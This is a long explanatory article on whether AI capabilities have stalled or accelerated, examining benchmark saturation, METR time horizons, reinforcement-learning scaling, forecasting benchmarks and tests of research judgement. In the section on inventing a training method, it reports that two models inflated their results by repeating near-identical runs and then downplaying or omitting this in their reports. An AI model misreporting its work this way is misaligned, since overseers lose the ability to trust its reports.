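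The famous results are also selected from many attempts. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, notes that the best AI mathematics has come from running models on whole lists of problems and keeping whatever they solve. If a model tries 200 open problems and solves ten, checking removes the 190 failures and leaves ten new theorems. But someone who asks one equally hard question has a 5% chance of a right answer, and can't tell whether it is right without a way to check it.

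Wood warns that it may often be easier for models to convince people that they have a proof than to produce a correct one. This is more worrying in everyday research, where readers are less expert and rarely check every step. She also points out that the unit distance proof didn't credit closely related earlier work. The omission didn't make the proof wrong, but readers of a research report with the same fault couldn't trace its claims to their sources.

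Williams suggests that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. If so, a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The low scores of leading models on Surge AI's long legal assignments make this plausible, though legal work also tests whether a model can work out what a client wants.

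Language models can make ordinary mistakes even on questions about mathematics. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared, whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before it was disproved. Claude replied that the problem was still open. An ordinary person who had looked it up that morning could have given a better answer.

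## Has progress slowed?

A chart of test scores can level off while the models on it keep improving at a constant rate. Suppose a company releases a model every year, each with an ability score one point higher than the last. It gives them all the same test, with a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 1. The formula that links ability to test results predicts these scores:

| Ability score | Expected test score | Gain over the previous model | Right answers for each wrong one |
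|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | | 0.14 |
| 1 | 27% | 15 points | 0.37 |
| 2 | 50% | 23 points | 1 |
| 3 | 73% | 23 points | 2.7 |
| 4 | 88% | 15 points | 7.4 |
| 5 | 95% | 7 points | 20 |
| 6 | 98% | 3 points | 55 |

The test separates models well only when their ability is close to its difficulty. This makes progress appear to speed up over the first three models and almost stop over the last three.

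In principle we can undo the distortion. If p is the score, then on this test

ability = 2 + ln(p/(1 − p)),

which turns 88% back into 4 and 95% back into 5. Near the top, though, the calculation needs more accuracy than most tests have. On a test of 200 questions, luck alone would put two equally good models three points apart, like the last two in the table, about one time in ten. Faulty questions do more damage. If the answer key is wrong on 5% of them, a perfect model scores 95%, and the formula will give it and all its successors an ability of about 5.

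### Faster on which scale?

Whether progress is speeding up depends on what we count, even on a test with plenty of room for higher scores. For the seven models in the table, ability rises steadily, test scores rise by less and less after the fourth model, and the number of right answers per wrong answer grows faster and faster.

Ability has no natural unit like the metre, so nobody can show that going from 50% to 60% on a test is as big a step as going from 80% to 90%. Any scale that keeps the models in the same order is consistent with the results, and a different choice of scale can turn a slowdown into a speed-up. This is also true of the ability score, whose steps are equal only in that each multiplies the odds of a right answer on a given test by the same amount.

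Which improvements matter most depends on the use. For someone who can't check a chatbot's answers, raising accuracy from 95% to 98% matters a great deal because it removes more than half of the errors. For a chemist who needs one good idea and can test a hundred, the first success may be worth more than any later improvement in the success rate.

The choice of scale doesn't affect whether this year's best model beats last year's, or whether progress suddenly changes speed. If ability starts growing twice as fast in a particular month, a chart on any smooth scale will bend in that month, and its slope will be twice as steep just after the bend as just before. A gradual curve is weaker evidence of a change in speed, because a different scale could straighten it.

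### The slowdown reports of late 2024

The best-known reports of a slowdown concerned pretraining. In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a much smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Some employees thought it wasn't reliably better at programming. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic a few days later. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on social media that "there is no wall".

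OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. The announcement included results for GPT-4o, an earlier model, and o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model. Developers train reasoning models, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition for high school mathematicians (AIME 2024) | 9% | 37% | 87% |
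| Short factual questions, without web search (SimpleQA) | 38% | 63% | 15% |

More pretraining had clearly helped with both mathematics and short factual questions. In mathematics, however, a cheaper model with a different kind of training had gained far more. The model with more pretraining gained more on short factual questions, because long reasoning can't supply a fact the model never stored. The reports were probably right that bigger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains than developers had hoped, which is roughly what the scaling law predicts. But they were a poor guide to the following year, because developers had already found another way to improve models. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, two months before the reports appeared.

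The change looked modest for a while. In August 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt observed in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that several training runs had been much bigger than GPT-4's and developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, yet no very large jump had followed. Greenblatt judged that progress on programming tasks was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, a smaller increase than some arguments for rapid progress in 2025 had suggested.

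### Did reasoning models speed things up?

By April 2026 there was enough data for a more careful test, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* examined four measures of progress.

| Measure | What it is built from | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many tests, combined into an ability score | Yes |
| METR's time horizon | Software tasks, by how long they take people | Yes |
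| Mathematics index | Several sets of mathematics problems | Yes |
| WeirdML index | Programs for unusual machine-learning problems | No sign of it |

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, which means a constant rate of progress. Another used one straight line for reasoning models and a separate one for the rest. A third was a line that could bend once, at the date that best fit the data. The other five curved upwards, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line there means a constant doubling time.

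A flexible curve can fit the past closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI scored the curves on data it hadn't used to fit them. For its Capabilities Index, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024, then measured how far off the curve was for models released over the next six months. It added the next release, fitted the curves again and repeated the process. It also tried four ways of selecting the data, such as keeping only models that set a record. Without this check, more frequent releases alone could make companies' progress seem faster.

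Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best across the three measures that showed acceleration. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The separate lines had an advantage because Epoch AI specified which models were reasoning models, whereas it estimated the date of the bend in the bent curve from the data. Several of the upward curves also predicted individual measures well. The evidence for a speed-up is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular growth rate.

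The data also cannot identify the cause. Within a few months, developers began to use more reinforcement learning, to let models compute for longer before answering, and to train them to write out their reasoning. Any of these could account for much of the change.

WeirdML's rules may explain why it shows no speed-up. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI points out that recent training hasn't focused on working under such limits. The index also includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily fail to show a change in the trend.

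Epoch AI warns that the three positive results come mainly from mathematics and programming. Companies have targeted these two areas, where computers can check the work automatically. The three measures are closer to repeated measurements of the same progress than to independent confirmations. In other areas, such as inheritance law, progress may have sped up less or not at all.

### How to measure a time horizon

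Epoch AI's second measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is easy to understand because its unit is the time people need to do a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by people who succeeded. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

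An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

chance of success = σ(b × log₂(h/t)).

Here t is how long the task takes a person, b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same logistic function that links ability scores to test results. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%, because the logarithm is zero when t equals h.

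A hypothetical agent with a two-hour horizon and b = 0.6 should complete 77% of half-hour tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is only 24 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though people often misread it as how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A tester can't create a long task by joining short ones, because METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

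The people timed are specialists who are new to the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time. An employee who already knows the project could often do the same work faster. The standard is therefore much higher than that of an ordinary person who looks something up, but lower than that of a specialist in their own job.

### From seconds to a day

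Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the horizon at about two seconds for GPT-2 and around three hours for GPT-5. That is a little over 12 doublings in six and a half years, or one about every six months.

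Later estimates show faster progress. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. With the new collection, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

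| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Greenblatt, first eight months of 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR in January 2026, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The last figure, about 110 days, is longer than January's. But changing the tasks alone had moved the January estimate by 20 days, so a difference of this size isn't good evidence of a slowdown. As a cruder check, the best horizon grew from about one hour to 27 in the 20 months after March 2025, which is a doubling every 4.2 months. By any of these figures, horizons are growing considerably faster than they did before 2024.

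The time a task takes people is still an uneven measure of how difficult it is for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The easy range can't explain the recent pace, because the best models had passed it by March 2025. If anything, comparing growth since then with growth across the easy range understates how much progress has sped up.

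### When the tasks run out

METR's tasks can become saturated too, but the result is a very uncertain estimate instead of a flat line. Once an agent succeeds at most of the long tasks, too few harder tasks remain to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

This happened in early 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 19 software tasks in the collection that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. The human times for many of the longest tasks were also guessed, not measured. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, so the 27-hour figure needed new tasks.

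Cotra's forecasts show how hard the pace is to judge, even for someone inside the organisation. In January 2026 Cotra expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours. After the Opus 4.6 result in February, Cotra called that much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the first forecast, but it comes from harder tasks than Cotra had in mind then, so it doesn't really show which forecast was better.

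The measure may stop making sense for tasks longer than a few weeks. Cotra notes that a team can divide a month's project into parts, though it can't usefully divide the job of fixing one small bug. Many long projects may be collections of shorter ones, so an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because the people on a project still benefit from understanding the whole of it. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* questions more broadly whether horizons are a coherent measure and whether anyone should extrapolate them. Steven Byrnes similarly objects to Ngo's framework, arguing that what a person does in a month matters as much as how long it takes.

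### How reliable are the human times?

The growth rate is much better established than any single horizon. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) stressed how imprecise the horizon estimates are. Its example was Claude Opus 4.5, which had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

Those intervals treat the human times as exact, which they aren't. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed the data to allow for errors in those times. An error as large as the typical difference between one person and another could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

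If people need twice as long for every task as METR estimates, all the horizons double. The ratio between last year's and this year's stays the same, and so does the doubling time.

Some errors also bias the horizons in opposite directions. METR averages the times of only successful attempts, which favours fast people. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its testers know less about each task than professionals who do similar work in their jobs.

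If METR gave the hardest tasks to the strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks will be shorter than a typical professional would need. Horizons for recent models would then be too low, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check this.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

The most important criticism is that METR's tasks are unlike most work. They come with complete instructions, need no knowledge of earlier conversations, and have results that a computer can mark. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how often researchers and businesspeople repost the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. The measurements don't support that, and METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could do every job.

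METR (2025) measured some of the gap itself by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt real requests from software projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. People then reviewed 15 of its submissions closely and found none good enough to add to the project without changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is long out of date, but newer models could also write code that passes tests and still falls short of what a maintainer would accept.

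The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November, that the gap was enormous and growing. Naam compared benchmark horizons with data on how employees use AI inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, Naam calculated a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

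Naam's 26.7 hours is close to METR's 27 only by coincidence. METR's figure is a 50% horizon from its own tasks. Naam estimated an 80% horizon, which METR never measured, by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons, so some of the gap could come from the conversion.

According to OpenAI's own data, its models do worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. OpenAI acknowledged this in November, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates without human help. We can roughly calculate the time horizons from these rates if we assume METR's kind of curve and treat all tasks in each group as having the group's geometric midpoint length, about 2.8 hours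 for one group and 5.7 hours for the other.

| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| *Implied 50% horizon* | *51 minutes* | *2 hours 13 minutes* |
| *Implied 80% horizon* | *13 minutes* | *16 minutes* |

The implied 80% horizon for October is close to the 12 minutes behind Naam's comparison, and it has hardly grown since March. At that level of success, Naam seems to be right that internal horizons are short and slow to grow. But the 50% horizon implied by the same data doubled about every five months, which is faster than METR's long-run trend. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's implied 50% horizon, which is still a large gap but much smaller than Naam's ratios.

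These figures rest on only two success rates for each month, and the 80% horizons are far below the lengths OpenAI reported, so the exact minutes are unreliable. The contrast between the two rows still makes sense, because agents improved most on long tasks between March and October, which made success depend less on length. Agents then reach 80% only on very short tasks, and they can fail even those for reasons unrelated to length.

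Some requests may be impossible, for instance because a file is missing. Naam lists this among the objections that readers raised. Suppose 15% of the tasks given to the invented agent with the two-hour horizon were impossible. Its 50% horizon would drop from 2 hours to about 80 minutes, but its 80% horizon would drop from 24 minutes to 5. An 80% horizon measured on real requests can therefore be very short even if the agent is good at every task that can be done.

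The kind of work also matters, and a single horizon for all of an office's work hides large differences. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks related to running models.

OpenAI's figures could be too high or too low, for several reasons. The company used an AI classifier to decide whether a task had succeeded. Its human completion times are estimates, whereas METR measures most of its own. OpenAI also says that the mix of tasks changed, so employees may simply have learned which tasks to hand over. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), says that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

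Naam's numbers are more relevant than METR's to anyone planning to leave an agent unsupervised, because few people would accept work that fails half the time. The 50% figures are more useful for judging whether progress has stopped, and they show internal success rates on long tasks at least doubling in seven months.

### Will the faster growth last?

There is good reason to expect the recent pace to ease. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of METR's January figures, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' spending on computing power.

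Reinforcement learning began as a very small part of training, so developers could expand it quickly by moving computing power from elsewhere. They can't keep doing this. Suppose a company's total computing power triples every year.

| Year | Total computing power | Share for reinforcement learning | Amount for reinforcement learning | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 1 | |
| 2 | 300 | 10% | 30 | 30 times |
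| 3 | 900 | 50% | 450 | 15 times |
| 4 | 2,700 | 50% | 1,350 | 3 times |

After the third year the share can at most double, and from then on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. If the speed-up came from the first two large increases, it should fade afterwards.

Growth hadn't clearly slowed by November 2026, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year. The forecast is also for slower growth, not a plateau. Another year at the recent pace would raise horizons from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks, while a year at the old pace would raise them to about 89 hours, or a little over two working weeks.

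AI could also offset the slowdown by helping to develop its successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used confidential data that Anthropic shared with METR. According to The Rundown AI, the main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought help from AI probably explained most of the increase. The assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the explanation.

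The public record alone is more ambiguous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the results for released models could also fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old rate. Only the results for unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend. However, in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, Google found that AI was automating some parts of its own research but that people remained involved, and that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration".

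## Are models also improving on questions whose answers are hard to check?

The clearest recent gains are on checkable tasks, such as writing code that a computer can test. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but limited the claim to "verifiable tasks". A lot of research consists of judgement tasks, whose results can be assessed only by informed opinion, or only much later. Examples include deciding whether a study is worth doing or an argument is good, and predicting whether a country will be in recession next year.

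If models stall near the level of ordinary people, it will probably be on questions whose answers are hard to check, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Suppose a training run needs a million scored attempts. A computer that checks one attempt a second would finish in about 12 days, while an expert who spends ten minutes on each would need about 80 working years. Even then, the training would reward only what the expert recognises as good.

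Models could still improve without such scores if skill at mathematics and programming carries over to other kinds of reasoning. Pretraining also exposes them to many examples of good judgement, though also to many of bad judgement.

Tests often show that models do badly on tasks that require judgement, but this isn't evidence that they have stopped improving. Suppose experts read ten research plans from each year's model, mark each plan out of 10, and call it useful if it gets at least 7. Suppose also that each model's marks have a standard deviation of 1.5.

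| Year | Average mark | Useful plans | Chance that none of the ten is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.4% | 96% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5% | 61% |
| 3 | 6 | 25% | 5% |

The plans improve by the same amount each year. But a tester who counts only useful plans will probably find none in the first two years, and may conclude that nothing has changed.

### METR's judgement tasks

Kinniment and colleagues' November update, which reported time horizons of up to 27 hours, also included judgement tasks from AI research. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

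Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees didn't consider a single AI-designed test useful. But METR's grades for the models' designs, quoted in the same summary, improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Opus 5.5.

Both statements can be true if a design has to be well above the bar before METR's staff would want to use it. The first describes a low level and the second a rising trend, as in the invented example. Kinniment and colleagues also conclude that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. However, two verbal grades can't show how fast models are improving or how many people could clear the same bar. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

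The philosophy task probably uses a dataset that METR (2026) had used in September to test Opus 5.5. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, created it for questions with no known answer and no accepted method of finding one, such as whether people have free will. They reasoned that experts who disagree about the answer can often still agree on whether an objection is good. They collected 951 critiques of short texts, which experts rated from 0 to 1 on qualities including strength, correctness and overall merit.

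One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. Therefore, Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated it 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. They gave 0.95, 1 and 1 to a better critique, which points to the second premise, since saying that all her beliefs are true endorses her moral beliefs too. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness, writing that the argument committed "a well-known fallacy". Someone who half remembers a philosophy course might well make the same mistake.

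Cooper and colleagues score a model by comparing its ranking of a text's critiques with an expert's. Suppose the expert scores three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the model ranks the last two in the wrong order. The error is the difference between those two scores divided by the number of possible pairs, or 0.4/3 ≈ 0.13. Swapping two critiques of similar quality therefore adds little to the error.

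In 2025 more capable models generally did better on the dataset, which suggests that general ability carries over to philosophy. But writing out their reasoning first usually didn't help, though it had helped greatly in mathematics. If that is still true, the methods behind the recent speed-up may be improving this kind of judgement much less.

The scores have two weaknesses. Cooper rated nearly all the critiques and is the only rater for many of them, so a model's score partly measures agreement with one philosopher. A model could also score well by recognising style, since the team's long critiques were almost always strong and the AI-written critiques were more often weak.

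### How to score a forecast

Forecasts are slow to check, but the result is usually clear once the event has happened, so they are a good test of whether slow feedback alone limits models' performance. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes only questions about events whose outcomes are still unknown, so no model can have read the answers.

It uses the Brier score, which is the average over all questions of

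(p − o)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by June. If it does, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Forecasters can expect the best score when they state the probability they actually believe. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, while one who says 100% can expect 0.30 (lower is better). ForecastBench therefore also tests how well models judge their own uncertainty.

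The public leaderboard adjusts scores for question difficulty and converts them to percentages using the formula (1 − √Brier) × 100, so a Brier score of 0.04 becomes 80%. Epoch AI explains that 100% is a perfect score and 50% is an uninformed guess.

### The public, superforecasters and models

ForecastBench compares language models with the general public and with superforecasters, people who have been exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting contests. In its first results, from 2024, superforecasters were the most accurate, and the median public forecast came second, ahead of every language model.

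A year later the public's median forecast had dropped to 22nd, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. The square roots of these scores give typical errors of about 32 and 28 percentage points. A median forecast is usually better than one person's, so a model that beats the median would probably beat most of the contributors too.

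Models were improving by about 0.016 points a year. At that rate they would close the 0.020-point gap with superforecasters in about 15 months, and the institute predicted that they would do so in late 2026.

AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system divides a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models, so an ordinary chatbot may do worse.

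AI systems first matched the superforecasters on questions generated from data such as share prices and economic statistics, where looking up many past figures helps. Questions from prediction markets, where people bet on or forecast events, more often concern something with no close precedent. In July, Cassi AI's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters on these questions too.

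The claim that models have caught up with superforecasters is still disputed. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *Not So Fast* that the models are being compared with how people performed in 2024. The institute hasn't collected superforecasts since then, so it has to estimate how those people would have done on newer questions, and it accepts that these estimates become less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

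Early leads can also disappear. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had been settled. On market questions at that time, the superforecasters' Brier score, where lower is better, was about 0.039 and the best AI system's was 0.059.

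Two scores can also be "statistically indistinguishable" because there are too few results to reveal a difference, and the superforecasters' score on market questions comes from only 57 settled questions. But even if superforecasters are still slightly ahead, models have gone from below the public's median forecast to roughly the superforecasters' level in about two years. Neither the level nor the trend on ForecastBench suggests that models are stalling near the level of ordinary people.

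### Choosing the next experiment

A researcher also has to decide which experiment to run next and what its result means. *TasteVal* tests this in eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data to train a model on. The model being tested describes an experiment, and a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carries it out. The human experts used the same agent, so programming skill doesn't decide the outcome.

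The 24 human experts and the models have the same limits of 40 hours of computing on one chip and 120 hours overall. The main measure is how efficiently they use their computing time. A model that needs 20 hours of computing to match what the best expert on the task achieved in 40 scores 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Fable 5.1 averaged about 1.7, but its interval included 1, so it may be no better than the experts. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

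The quality of their final results grew much more slowly. Measured against the experts' results, it doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of a speed-up. An invented example shows how efficiency can grow so much faster than quality:

| Hours of computing | Expert's score | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

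Model A reaches the expert's final score of 1.0 in half the time and Model B in a quarter of the time, so their efficiencies are 2 and 4. But B's final score is only 9% higher than A's. As on the inheritance question, a small gain in quality corresponds to many hours of work.

*TasteVal* therefore shows that models perform well and are improving, but how fast they seem to improve depends on whether one measures computing time saved or better results. Its tasks are also only partly a test of judgement. Choosing an experiment takes judgement, but the tasks were designed so that each experiment quickly produces a score that is easy to check.

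### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model after pretraining. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper on that method.

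GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Accounting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't help.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. If a useless method's results vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its report.

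Newer models did better, but they had probably learned about the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly recreating it. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but stopped after several experiments had discouraging results. Even when Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the paper itself, it didn't match the published result. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one.

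The models in the test did poorly on one demanding problem. The test doesn't show whether models are improving, because it covers only a few recent models and the later ones had an advantage. Owen and Bye still believe that today's models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

### Answering an open research question

A model trying to match a published method has a number to aim for. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents without such a target. They gave the agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each paper, and the papers' original authors judged the results.

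The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions themselves. The authors clearly rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues tried another model with different software, it failed in the same ways.

Because the papers were unpublished, the agents can't have read the answers. The judges wrote the papers, so they know the subject exceptionally well, but they may also be hard to please when someone else tackles their question differently. With only two papers, the success rate is very uncertain. An agent that could satisfy the authors three times in ten would still fail on both papers about half the time.

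Kirgis and colleagues measured only how well these agents performed in mid-2026. They didn't compare the results with those of older models, so their study provides no evidence that progress has stopped. It does show that an agent can complete days of technical work and still not answer the question, which is a serious problem for anyone who hands over a whole project.

### Deciding what is worth studying

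The agents in these three studies were told what to work on. Researchers usually have to choose, and several recent tests suggest that models are weaker at choosing a problem than at designing a study.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals and discussed their disagreements, and the final test of 92 pairs used only judgements they were confident about. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. The 95% interval for Fable 5 is about 50% to 69%, so it may have done little better than chance.

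Baig and colleagues measure agreement with researchers, which isn't quite the same as good judgement. A model that correctly spotted a promising idea the researchers had underrated would score lower for it. Nobody will know which proposals were better until someone carries out the research, and perhaps not even then.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. However, a model could choose worse questions than a leading political scientist and still choose better ones than almost everyone else.

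Everyday work in a research organisation is another useful test, because employees have to meet a standard without a detailed marking scheme. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's own Capabilities Index. This result is also about the models' level of ability, and a model could have improved a great deal and still fallen short of that standard.

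### How all these findings can be true

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in the tasks they gave models. Some studies also measured only how good models are, while others measured how quickly models are improving.

| Study | When feedback arrives | What decides success | Human comparison | Level or trend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues, designing tests | After staff review the design | Staff opinion | A standard set by METR's staff | Level and rough trend |
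| Cooper and colleagues | After experts rate the critique | Agreement with expert ratings | Experts in the subject | Level across models |
| ForecastBench | After the event | What happened | The public and superforecasters | Both |
| *TasteVal* | After each experiment | A numerical score | Best of at least two experts | Both |
| Owen and Bye | After each training run | Gain over an existing method | A successful published method | Level |
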